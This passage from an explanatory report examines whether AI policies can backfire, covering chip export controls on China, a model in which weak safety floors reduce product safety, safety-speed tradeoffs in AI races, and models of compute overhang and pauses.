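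The true figure is uncertain because other Chinese companies also make AI chips, and rented and smuggled chips replace some of the lost imports. Nvidia also might not have been able to supply China with so many chips when every country wanted them. But Chinese production would have to be about five times Huawei's to close the gap. The H200s held up in Hong Kong alone have about two-thirds as much computing power as everything Huawei will make in 2026. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

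The Chinese government also restricts purchases of American chips, which complicates the comparison. If it would have done so anyway to protect Huawei, the controls deprived China of less computing power than this calculation implies. If it does so because the controls showed the danger of depending on American chips, the lost imports are an effect of the controls, even when the US government is willing to allow sales. Chinese developers would then be giving up computing power now for a domestic chip industry that might serve them better in the 2030s.

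Studies of individual companies can help answer this question, but they have mostly measured other effects of the controls. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with other suppliers. The affected suppliers were more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover, and their profits and employment fell. The study did not measure how much more China produced as a result.

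A similar comparison of Chinese chipmakers would be hard to interpret. The US government targeted the most advanced companies, which might have grown fastest anyway. And if a company can't fill its orders after losing access to foreign tools, its customers may go to a rival that kept access, so the controls would have caused part of the rival's growth.

### How to tell a faster chip industry from a slower AI sector

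It would be evidence that the controls sped up China's chip industry if it produced more than the country's earlier plans and subsidies would have achieved, not counting chips that depend on stockpiled foreign parts. Huawei's production in 2027 will help test this because its stockpile should be gone by then. If output keeps rising with Chinese memory and better yields, the industry has become more capable, but a fall would mean that some of the recent growth depended on foreign parts.

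To judge whether the controls slowed Chinese AI, researchers would need to measure the quality of Chinese models and all the computing power Chinese developers can use, wherever the chips are and whoever made them. One test comes from the brief period in 2026 when several large Chinese internet companies were each able to obtain about 10,000 H200 chips. If their models then improved faster than those of similar companies that got none, that would suggest a shortage of chips had been holding them back, though stronger companies may also have been better at getting chips.

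The rule on remote access could also show how much Chinese developers depend on rented chips. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days from November 19, 2026 to obtain a license. If officials enforce the rule and Chinese models then fall further behind, rented chips were supplying much of the developers' computing power. If the gap stays the same, the developers either found other computing power or needed less of it than officials assumed.

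## Can a weak AI safety rule be worse than none?

In a mathematical model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), a safety requirement that an AI product already meets can make the product less safe, even though the company doesn't have to change anything to comply. Their paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026.

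The result depends on two companies sharing the work. A large developer trains a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East, 2026), Laufer gives the example of software that summarizes doctors' notes. The developer decides how to train and test the model and what safeguards to include. The medical software company then checks the model in clinical settings, arranges human review and monitors errors.

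### How the two companies divide the work

In the simplest version of the model, safety is a single number. The developer brings the technology to a safety level of β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁, the safety of the finished product. Buyers pay *r* for each unit of safety. The developer keeps a share δ of the revenue, and the specialist keeps the rest:

developer's payoff = δ*r*β₁ − c₀β₀²

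specialist's payoff = (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The second term in each line is the cost of that company's own safety work, and each additional unit of safety costs more than the last. If either company would lose money, it drops out and both get nothing.

A regulator can set a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer's model, for the specialist's finished product, or for both. Call the floor on the finished product θ. The specialist moves last, so its choice comes first in the analysis. It adds safety until the next improvement would cost more than its share of the extra revenue, or until it reaches the floor, whichever is higher:

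β₁ = the larger of θ and β₀ + (1 − δ)*r* ÷ 2c₁

The developer can predict this response, which leaves it with two options if it has no floor of its own. It can supply as much safety as it would without a rule:

β₀ = δ*r* ÷ 2c₀

Or it can supply the least that keeps the specialist from dropping out, and let the specialist do the rest:

β₀ = θ − √((1 − δ)*r*θ ÷ c₁), or zero if this is negative

The developer picks whichever pays more.

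### A floor of 0.4 that lowers safety from 0.5

In this example, *r* and both costs are 1, and the developer gets 80 percent of the revenue. Without a rule, the developer supplies 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.4 and the specialist adds 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.1, so the product's safety is 0.5. The developer's payoff is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4² = 0.24.

Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.4 and asks nothing of the developer. The product already passes, but the developer can do better by cutting its own contribution:

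β₀ = 0.4 − √(0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.12

developer's payoff = 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.12² ≈ 0.31

The specialist can't sell anything below 0.4, so it adds just enough to reach that level. The developer loses a fifth of its revenue but saves more than 90 percent of its safety costs. Without the rule, the same cut would not have been worthwhile. The specialist would have added only its usual 0.1, leaving the product at 0.22 and reducing the developer's payoff to 0.16.

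The specialist does nearly three times as much safety work as before, and its payoff falls from 0.09 to zero. The specialist adds about 0.18 of safety while the developer removes 0.28, an offset ratio of about 1.5.

The paper's example is milder. The developer starts with half the revenue, and the safety floor is 0.49. If the split stays fixed, the developer's contribution falls from 0.25 to zero, and the specialist does all the work needed to reach 0.49. Laufer and colleagues instead let the companies renegotiate after they learn of the rule, choosing the split that maximizes their combined payoff. The developer then gets about 88 percent of the revenue and supplies half of the safety, but the product's safety still ends at 0.49.

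### Which floors backfire?

Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split of the revenue that gives each company a share, there is a minimum safety requirement for the specialist, somewhat below the unregulated level of safety, that makes the product less safe. If the requirement is only slightly below that level, the developer gives up almost no revenue but can still save a large part of its costs.

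The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer gets more of the revenue. With costs and *r* still at 1, the product's safety without a rule is 0.5 however the revenue is split. If the developer's share is 20 percent, floors between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire. The range starts at 0.375 for a 50 percent share and at about 0.30 for an 80 percent share. Floors below the range have no effect, because relying on them would cost the developer too much revenue. The most damaging floor is therefore the lowest one that changes the developer's behavior. With an 80 percent share, a floor of 0.31 would leave the product's safety at 0.31, lower than it would be with a floor of 0.4.

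A floor at or above 0.5 can't reduce safety in this way, because any product that reaches the market has to meet it. The developer may still shift work to the specialist, but the finished product is at least as safe as before. If the floor is too high, nobody sells the product, which happens above 1.8 in the 80 percent example. That leaves a wide range of floors that improve safety even though they apply only to the specialist.

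The full model also includes performance, a second quality that buyers pay for. In a later version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues prove that weak floors can still backfire if, without a rule, both companies would invest in safety and performance. Backfires also appeared in their simulations under all three methods they tested for letting the companies bargain over revenue.

### How a rule can help both companies

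Setting minimum safety levels for both companies can raise safety and profits together. The table continues the 80 percent example and adds a third case, in which the developer must supply a safety level of at least 0.5 and the finished product must reach 0.7.

| | No rule | Floor of 0.4 on the specialist only | Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 0.7 on the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety from the developer | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
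| Safety from the specialist | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Safety of the product | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Developer's payoff | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Specialist's payoff | 0.09 | 0 | 0.10 |

Both companies earn more than they would without a rule, but agreement alone wouldn't hold them to these levels, because the specialist moves last. Once the developer has supplied 0.5, the specialist earns 0.11 by adding its usual 0.1 and only 0.10 by adding the promised 0.2. The developer expects the specialist to break its promise, which would leave the developer with 0.23 if it kept its own. It supplies 0.4 instead and earns 0.24.

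A legal floor makes the companies' promises believable by removing the option to break them. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives each company some revenue, some pair of floors slightly above the unregulated levels benefits both. They suggest this could help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation. A contract specifying each company's safety work could have the same effect, but in the model the companies can only agree on how to divide the revenue.

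Covering both companies isn't enough if the developer's floor is too low. If the specialist's floor is 0.4, a developer with a floor of 0.2 could still profit by cutting back. The developer's floor would have to be at least 0.28 to prevent this.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The model assumes that buyers pay for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither company would supply any without a rule, so no floor could make the product less safe. Hospitals have good reason to pay for software that summarizes notes accurately. Buyers have much less reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers, such as those that stop an AI from helping with cyberattacks. The model therefore gives little reason to worry about weak rules against harms that buyers don't pay to prevent, which include many of the most serious ones.

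It also assumes one developer and one specialist. Most developers sell the same model to many specialists, and a rule may cover only some of them. Suppose all the specialists are like the one in the example, and the developer's costs grow with its customer base, so that it would still supply 0.4 without a rule. If half of the specialists face a floor of 0.4, the developer's best way to rely on the rule is to supply 0.2. Covered products then reach 0.4 and the others reach 0.3, for an average of 0.35. The developer's payoff per specialist is:

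0.8 × 0.35 − 0.2² = 0.24

This equals what it would earn by supplying 0.4, so cutting back is more profitable only if the floor covers more than half of its business. A rule for medical AI alone probably wouldn't lead a developer to weaken a model it also sells to banks and law firms, though the developer might spend less on a separate medical version. Laufer and colleagues' example of a backfire has three specialists, but all face the same floor.

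Competition between developers should also make a backfire less likely. A specialist left with no profit would look for another supplier. A rival developer that supplied 0.2 instead of 0.12 would leave the specialist with a payoff of 0.04 and still earn 0.28. The paper doesn't model this competition.

Perfect compliance is another simplification. If the floor applies to every specialist but some ignore it, the calculation is the same as for partial coverage, so the developer cuts back only if it expects more than half to comply. Noncompliance makes cutting back less attractive to the developer, but more harmful if it happens anyway. With 90 percent compliance, the developer would supply 0.12, and the products of specialists who ignored the rule would reach only 0.22.

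Finally, Laufer and colleagues' mathematical model treats safety as one number, so the specialist can make up for any work the developer skips. But Laufer notes in an article that a specialist can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying AI model. If regulators can't find them either, a product could pass its test and be less safe than the mathematical model predicts. If regulators can find them, the specialist may need the developer's help to meet the floor, which gives the developer a reason to keep doing the work. Laufer and colleagues also acknowledge that adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards, whereas their specialist can only add safety.

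The model also leaves out politics. A weak rule could build support for a stronger one or be passed instead of it. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe, but considers weaker rules because they may be easier to pass in the meantime.

### Trading safety for speed

A different argument, about rivals instead of business partners, is that competitors may respond to a safer technology by moving faster or deploying something more powerful. For example, a developer might accept up to 15 percentage points of extra disaster risk to win a race. If a careful release carries a 2 percent risk and a rushed one 25 percent, the developer is careful. If researchers then cut the risk of a rushed release to 12 percent, rushing adds only 10 points, so the developer rushes, and the risk it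 takes rises from 2 to 12 percent. If they had cut the risk of rushing to 1 percent, the developer would still have rushed, but the risk would have fallen from 2 to 1 percent.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, analyzes a race of this kind between two countries. Each country learns more about a technology over time. At every step it can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both countries. A disaster lowers each country's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by a smaller amount, which the paper calls enmity.

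In one calculation, enmity is 0.3 and one country is a step behind. If deploying the most powerful version carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster, both countries always deploy it. Between 17 and 20 percent, the country that is behind can hold back, and above 20 percent the leader can hold back too. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 percent would therefore lead both countries to deploy that version, raising the overall chance of a disaster. These figures describe the safest outcome the countries could settle on, and real rivals might do worse.

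Safety advances are more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals are already taking the larger risk and have less caution to give up. A related model by Trager and others gives a similar result. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that companies already pushing performance as far as they practically can have little room to convert extra safety into speed, while companies that hold back for safety's sake have more. It also says that an increase in total risk requires restrictive assumptions and is highly unlikely in practice. Usually, the extra risk-taking offsets only part of the safety gain, as with drivers who wear seat belts.

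Both arguments apply only if someone is already careful voluntarily. If buyers don't pay for safety, or rivals are already racing as fast as they can, a rule or a safety advance has no voluntary caution to displace. In both models, a large enough improvement also helps.

But they have different implications for regulation. Laufer's developer cuts back on safety because a law makes someone else responsible for the finished product. The countries in *Safety Not Guaranteed* take more risk because nothing stops them from using a safety gain to move faster. A minimum safety standard for the systems they deploy would limit this, but a rule that required more safety research without limiting the risk of the systems companies release would not.

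### What evidence would settle it?

No published study seems to have tested either model on real AI companies. The EU's AI Act may provide a chance to test the first. Its duties for general-purpose AI models already apply, but most of its duties for high-risk products, including products built on those AI models, don't start until December 2027 or later. In the first model, a floor on the developer alone can't backfire, so any backfire should appear only as the later deadlines approach.

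Researchers could run the same safety tests on general-purpose models and on the finished products before and after those deadlines. Because AI models keep changing, the best comparison would be with risks that the product rules don't cover. If Laufer and colleagues are right, developers would do less about the risks that the rules do cover, unless the developers' own requirements were strong enough to prevent that. Specialists would spend more and earn less, and finished products that once exceeded the legal minimum would cluster just above it, like Japanese cars at the weight steps. If specialists instead demanded more safety work from developers, or if the products stayed well above the minimum, that would count against Laufer and colleagues' model.

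Researchers could test the second model by looking at what developers do when a better safety technique becomes available. If developers release powerful systems sooner or supervise them less, they are trading some of the added safety for speed. To show that the technique backfired, researchers would also have to measure total harm. Because serious accidents are rare, they would probably have to count near misses.

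Experiments can test parts of the argument sooner. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to what their opponents had done and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. This supports the idea that competition makes people take risks, but it doesn't show that they take more risks when the technology becomes safer. A follow-up could lower the chance of disaster for some participants and test whether they cause more disasters than the rest.

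## Would a pause or slowdown of frontier AI backfire?

Proposals to slow frontier AI range from short waiting periods between models to an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Supporters mostly want to give researchers time to learn how to control such systems. The best-known objection on safety grounds is that a pause would create a compute overhang. Computing power would build up unused, and once the pause ended, developers could use it to advance faster than they would have without the pause.

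If the compute available for AI doubles every six months, developers have four times as much after a one-year pause as when they stopped, and about 1,000 times as much after five years. But even if they caught up completely, models would never be more capable than they would have been without the pause. The overhang would make the pause backfire only if the speed of the catch-up did more harm than the delay prevented.

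### What the overhang argument assumes

The argument holds only if the pause ends, hardware keeps improving in the meantime, developers can use the new hardware quickly, and rapid progress is more dangerous than steady progress. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, an article from a group that studies the future of AI, gives reasons to doubt the first three conditions.

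Governments seldom lift restrictions completely. The coalition that won a ban usually still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry that opposes the ban has less money and influence. When biologists ended their pause on recombinant DNA experiments in 1975, strict guidelines replaced it. A pause of a few months with a fixed end date would probably end on time, but little hardware would accumulate during it. The sudden collapse of a long-running international agreement is more worrying.

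Hardware might improve more slowly during a pause, because AI developers are among the main buyers of advanced chips. How much more slowly depends on what the pause covers. If it stops companies from training new models but lets them keep serving customers, they will still want more and better chips. Algorithms could also keep improving, so developers would get more out of whatever hardware had built up.

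Developers might not be able to use the new hardware at once, because a ban would drive away investors and staff. AI Impacts expects investors to return sooner than researchers, who would have started other careers. A pause of a few months would cause much less of this delay, because companies would keep their researchers and could plan experiments to run as soon as it ended. But developers who rely on each model to help build the next would still have to build the models in between.

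Rapid progress could be more dangerous because safety researchers would have less time to study each new model, and society would have less time to adapt to it. But it also shortens the time people live with each dangerous model before researchers replace it, so it could raise or lower the overall risk.

### Has an overhang happened before?

AI Impacts looked for cases in which a technology showed steady growth, then a pause with an outside cause such as a law or a war, then a burst of growth driven by inputs that had improved in the meantime. It searched several hundred graphs in two collections of data, one with 135 entries on the cost and production of various technologies and the other with 21 case studies of technological progress.

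The closest match was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and made little progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, which became easier for private buyers to get after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and the record then climbed rapidly for two years, but it remained below its prewar trend before stalling again. Few people were spending money on breaking the record. With a more important technology, developers might have adopted an advance like the jet engine sooner, and progress might have caught up more gradually.

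Fiber-optic cables followed the expected pattern more closely, with a pause and then a return to the old trend. But the cause of the pause was technical, since the next generation of cables needed three separate improvements at once. Alcohol might have been a better test, because the United States banned it from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods kept improving. AI Impacts found no usable data on production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

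The search is good evidence that overhangs are uncommon, but weaker evidence that AI would not have one. Governments have rarely halted a technology while its most important input kept improving, so most of the graphs could not have shown an overhang. Many of the graphs had no clear trend against which to measure the effect of a pause, and a search for full catch-up could miss partial catch-up. AI is also increasingly able to do much of the research needed to improve itself, which none of these technologies could do.

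### State hazard and step hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two sources of danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard is the danger, per month, of using a model of a given capability. Step hazard is the danger of each advance to a stronger model, whose behavior nobody yet knows.

Suppose a model carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe for each month of use, and the advance to the next model carries a 5 percent risk. If developers advance after four months, the risks add up to about 9 percent. If they take eight months, the total is about 13 percent, because the delay adds four months of use and leaves the risk of the advance unchanged. The delay reduces the total only if safety researchers use the extra time to remove more than 4 percentage points of risk.

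Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a model of AI development on this distinction. The danger per month is:

hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the state hazard of the current model, *k* is the step hazard per unit of progress, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves both kinds of hazard, including for later, stronger models.

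### Slowing down when safety research achieves nothing

Gan's main scenario starts when AI can do all of software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute doubles research speed. The risk is low at first, and three quarters of it falls in the last three months.

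The table shows what different rules do in this scenario if safety research turns out to be useless.

| Rule | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None (full speed) | 75% |
| Companies use 7.7% of their compute to advance AI instead of 50% | 80.4% |
| Researchers may use only the AI model from 21 months earlier | 91.8% |
| 12-month pause at the start | 70.3% |

Cutting the compute for research adds 5.4 percentage points of risk because developers spend longer at every level of capability, including the most dangerous ones. Making researchers use old models adds 16.8 points because it slows them most near the end. The pause lowers risk by 4.7 points. Developers spend an extra year with the weakest and safest model, then use the compute they have accumulated to move through the dangerous levels faster. After the pause, they reach the strongest model in about 11 months instead of 18, so it arrives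 only about five months late.

This faster progress is the compute overhang, and here it makes the pause safer. In simplified notation, the change in total hazard is:

Δ*H* = *d* × *h*(*F*₀) − ∫ *h*(*F*) × *s*(*F*) d*F*

*F* is the level of capability, *F*₀ is the level at which development pauses, and *d* is the length of the pause in months. The first term is the hazard of waiting. In the second term, *s*(*F*) is the time that developers save at each later level because they have more compute, and the integral adds up the hazard they avoid from *F*₀ to the end. For a 12-month pause at the start:

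Δ*H* = 12 × 0.00235 − 0.201 ≈ −0.173

Total hazard, *H*, falls from 1.386 to 1.213, so the chance of catastrophe, 1 − e^(−*H*), falls from 75 percent to 70.3 percent. A later pause holds development at a more dangerous level, so more risk builds up during the pause. A 12-month pause that starts after about month 13 increases the overall risk.

### When catching up does add danger

Gan assumes that step hazard per month is proportional to speed. If developers make the same progress twice as fast, the monthly step hazard doubles but lasts half as long, so the total stays the same. Gan notes, citing Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026), that an overhang could add risk if hazard rises more than in proportion to speed. For example, if doubling the speed quadrupled the monthly step hazard, the total would double.

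Faster progress could raise step hazard if people need a minimum amount of time to notice a problem and respond to it. For example, a company with six months between releases can learn from one model's failures before it trains the next, but it may not find them in time if it has only two weeks. Nobody has measured how AI risk changes with speed, so the main dispute about the overhang remains open. Even if step hazard did rise this way, a pause would backfire only if the increase outweighed the state hazard that faster progress avoids and any benefit from safety research during the pause.

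### When safety research works

If safety research is productive, an early pause is worth much more. Gan values each month of a pause as the future hazard that research removes minus the hazard of waiting:

value of a month = *m* × *A* − *w*

*A* is the hazard still ahead, *w* is the monthly hazard of standing still, and *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month. This version assumes that developers resume at their old pace, so there is no overhang. At the start of the scenario, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.00235, so a month's delay reduces total hazard if *m* is more than about 0.0017, which means safety research must remove only about 0.2 percent of later hazard each month. Gan's scenario assumes 8.3 percent.

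With that much progress, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 15 percent. This assumes the developer moves its research chips to safety work during the pause and then advances at its original pace. In another version, the developer starts the pause six weeks later and afterwards uses its extra compute to catch up, which leaves a 20 percent risk. Catching up gives safety researchers less time with the later models, which probably explains part of the difference.

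These numbers depend on judgments at every step. Gan chose the 8.3 percent figure to match the AI Futures Project's guess that strict safety reviews would cut the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent. Others think the risk without those reviews is far lower, and the median AI researcher in surveys that Gan cites put it at 5 to 10 percent. The results also depend on early models being much safer than later ones. If today's models were already very dangerous, waiting while they remained in use would be riskier.

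### Other ways a pause could backfire

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists 14 ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. One is the compute overhang. Most of the others that would make AI itself more dangerous involve relocation, military exemptions, cheating or lost credibility.

A pause or slowdown could shift frontier AI work to less cooperative countries or secret projects, where developers could take less care. Total harm could rise even if little of the work moved, because one reckless project could cause a global catastrophe. But a frontier project needs so many chips that it would be hard to hide.

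**Military exemptions.** A government might exempt national security work from a pause, which would push researchers and chips from companies to the military. Bostrom expects this shift to bring more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work.

Some countries might sign an agreement and secretly break it. The governments most willing to deceive the others would then have the most advanced systems. Even false accusations of cheating could start a conflict.

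**Lost credibility.** If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to accept one later, when it would do more good. Even a campaign that fails to win a pause could have the same effect if no disaster follows its warnings.

Bostrom also worries that a pause could cause a recession, require oppressive enforcement, or become a permanent ban that denies people the benefits of superintelligence. These could be good reasons to oppose a pause, but they are not backfires in the strict sense. The fear of a permanent ban also conflicts with the fear of an overhang, which depends on the pause ending.

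Bostrom describes these possibilities as "many and quite plausible" but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Some would be less of a problem if the leading developer paused voluntarily while it was still ahead. Such a pause would need no new government powers and would end automatically when a competitor caught up. It might be short, though, because the leader may be only a few months ahead.

### What if a rival keeps going?

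How long one country could pause alone depends on how quickly others would catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would reach the same level in about six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which a rival six months behind needs a year to catch up, because most of its progress comes from learning what the leader has already discovered, and it has less to learn as the gap closes.

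A rule that makes the leading country's AI safer can increase the danger to the world, because the rival can also cause a catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, if we ignore the rival, a cap on monthly risk lowers the risk from the leader's AI from 75 percent to 65 percent. When the rival is racing, the same cap raises the global risk from 80 percent to 97 percent. The table gives the global risk under two assumptions about when the danger ends.

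| Rule in the leading country | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger continues until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| None (both race) | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for advancing AI, at least 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Cap on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Old models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

The cap on risk backfires because it slows the leader most when AI is already very capable. The rival then catches up, with a dangerous system of its own and less safety knowledge. The pause works better because it comes early and the leader stays ahead until it ends. But nearly all of its benefit depends on whether the country that finishes first can stop the other's AI from causing a catastrophe. If it can't, the pause reduces the risk only from 99 to 94 percent.

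Whether the rival would race is also uncertain. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that one country's decision to race makes others more likely to do the same, so planning for a race can help start one. They also question racing supporters' assumption that the winner could dominate everyone else. If winning is worth less than governments think, they have less reason to accept the extra risk of racing.

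Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to work out when two countries would choose to pause. Their model assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both countries consider losing control of AI much worse than losing the race, each pauses out of self-interest. If they worry less about losing control and are almost level, both race. In between, either each country will pause only if it trusts the other to do so, or the leader pauses while the country behind races to overtake it, the outcome critics of a one-sided pause fear.

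### Agreements that weaken as compute grows

Supporters of a long pause generally accept that it would have to be international. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, and require approval for runs above 10²². Inspectors would track AI chips and monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence.

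The proposal addresses several objections to a pause. A ban on research would limit improvements in algorithms, inspections would make cheating harder, and other countries would face pressure to join. The restrictions would have no fixed end date for developers to prepare for, and Scher and colleagues expect that they might need to last for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal would mean giving up useful AI, impose costs on industry, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and end the American lead. They also say that the political will doesn't yet exist.

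Tracking chips does not by itself stop their number from growing, and that growth could weaken the agreement. In Gan's scenario, a country that secretly resumed work at the start of a joint pause would need 12 months to overtake the leader. If it resumed after a year, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have more compute. The longer the pause lasted, the less time other countries would have to discover the cheating and respond, so they would have to pay for more intensive monitoring.

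The agreement holds as long as each country gains more from it than the monitoring costs. In Gan's main example, it holds for about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would fail after 11 months. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research would extend it to more than 25 months, because cooperation would be safer and so more valuable. Gan chose illustrative values for how much governments care about winning and avoiding catastrophe, so the durations are much less reliable than the overall pattern.

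An agreement that collapsed this way would also leave both countries with the unused compute that critics of a pause worry about. Governments could reduce both problems by limiting the growth of compute as well as its use, for example through controls on the few companies that make the most advanced chipmaking equipment. The time available to respond to cheating would then stop shrinking, and less unused hardware would be available when the pause ended.

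But if safety research achieves nothing, a pause that also limits compute could raise the risk. In Gan's first model, an early pause helps in that case only because developers later pass through the dangerous levels faster. If compute didn't grow during the pause, they wouldn't speed up, and the pause would raise the risk from 75 percent to 75.7 percent. That increase is small compared with how much a pause could reduce the risk if safety research works even moderately well.

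### How much depends on safety research

Bostrom favors moving quickly toward superintelligence and then pausing briefly before its full release. Safety research would progress much faster at that point because researchers could test the actual system and use it to help with their work. In Gan's scenario, a pause at the start is better, partly because the models are already dangerous while developers wait, whereas Bostrom's system mostly becomes dangerous when developers release it.

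They also make different assumptions about safety research. If Gan assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of the early knowledge no longer applies to later models, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to about month nine. Waiting until then lowers risk by only about three percentage points compared with starting at once. A late pause is therefore a gamble that developers can contain a very capable system while they study it.

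Better safety research doesn't always justify a longer pause. Bostrom's simplest model asks when to release superintelligence to maximize the life expectancy of people alive today. They would live another 40 years on average without it and 1,400 years if it succeeds. The best delay in years is:

*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

*p* is the risk of catastrophe from an immediate release, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it. *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates without superintelligence and with it, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If *p* is 20 percent, the formula gives these results:

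| Reduction in risk each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

In the model, waiting leads to more deaths than it prevents if research makes almost no progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast. The model excludes future generations, so anyone who gives weight to their survival would wait longer.

However productive safety research is, a country can safely pause alone only while its lead lasts. In Gan's first model, a pause while AI is still relatively safe lowers the risk whether or not safety research works, as long as compute keeps growing and hazard does not rise faster than speed. But if developers slow down throughout development and learn nothing about safety, the risk rises. How long a pause should last, when it should start and whether a general slowdown helps all depend on how much danger a month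 of safety research removes, which nobody has measured.

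## How can AI safety rules be designed so that they do not backfire?

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. One signer warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse." Lawmakers can guard against most of the ways a rule might backfire, but every safeguard has drawbacks, and most of the evidence comes from other technologies.

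### Leaving no time to rush

Nobody can rush to beat a rule that is already in effect. In May 2020 the Canadian government banned about 1,500 models of assault-style firearm, effective the same day. Two years later it proposed a freeze on handgun sales, which did not take effect for almost five months. Gun shops reported a surge in sales that summer, and the government stopped most handgun imports in August to limit the surge.

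A rule issued without notice is more likely to contain mistakes, because few people outside the government have checked it. Officials invited comments on the October 2022 chip controls only after issuing them. This left Chinese companies little time to stockpile, but Nvidia soon designed chips just under the limits. Outside experts might have spotted this loophole if the government had consulted them first.

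Lawmakers can avoid part of this trade-off by fixing the cut-off date when they announce a rule, then consulting on the details. When Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990, it gave old power plants free pollution permits based mainly on the fuel they had burned from 1985 to 1987. Those years were over, so no company could earn extra permits by polluting more. An AI law could likewise exempt only models that finished training before the government published the bill. This would be hard on a company halfway through an expensive training run, and if the bill stalled, developers could spend years not knowing what they would have to do.

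A law that also covers existing models gives companies even less reason to rush. The Acid Rain Program applied to plants that earlier rules had exempted, and by 2007 power plants emitted 43 percent less sulfur dioxide than in 1990, although cheap low-sulfur coal also helped. The owners could fairly object that their plants were legal when built, but free permits and several years' notice made the change easier to accept. AI developers need less time, since they can usually add safeguards to a model more cheaply than a utility can rebuild a plant. But they can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

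### Making it pointless to move

A government can apply a rule to everything sold or used in its territory, wherever it comes from. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Congress required tankers visiting American ports to have double hulls, starting with new ships and extending to old ones by 2015. Shipowners couldn't avoid the rule by registering their ships in another country, and in 1992 the UN's shipping agency adopted a similar rule worldwide. Yip, Talley and Jin (2011) estimated that double hulls reduced the size of spills in tanker accidents by 62 percent. In the meantime, owners could still use their old ships on other routes, and one single-hulled tanker, the *Prestige*, broke up off Spain in 2002.

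The equivalent for AI is to require every model offered in a country, including those trained abroad, to meet that country's safety standard. This works only on developers who want customers there, and some may withhold their products instead of complying, as several companies have done in Europe. The requirement also does not cover a foreign developer that keeps its best model for its own use.

Governments can also charge for the harm done in making an import. Since January 2026 the EU has applied a carbon levy to imports of steel, cement, aluminum and a few other products, minus any carbon price the producer paid at home. Suppose making a ton of steel emits 2 tons of carbon dioxide and a permit costs €75 per ton of carbon dioxide. Ignoring free permits, a mill that left Europe would save €150 per ton of steel without the levy. If it still sold 60 percent of its steel in Europe, the levy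 would reduce its average saving to:

€150 × 0.4 = €60 per ton

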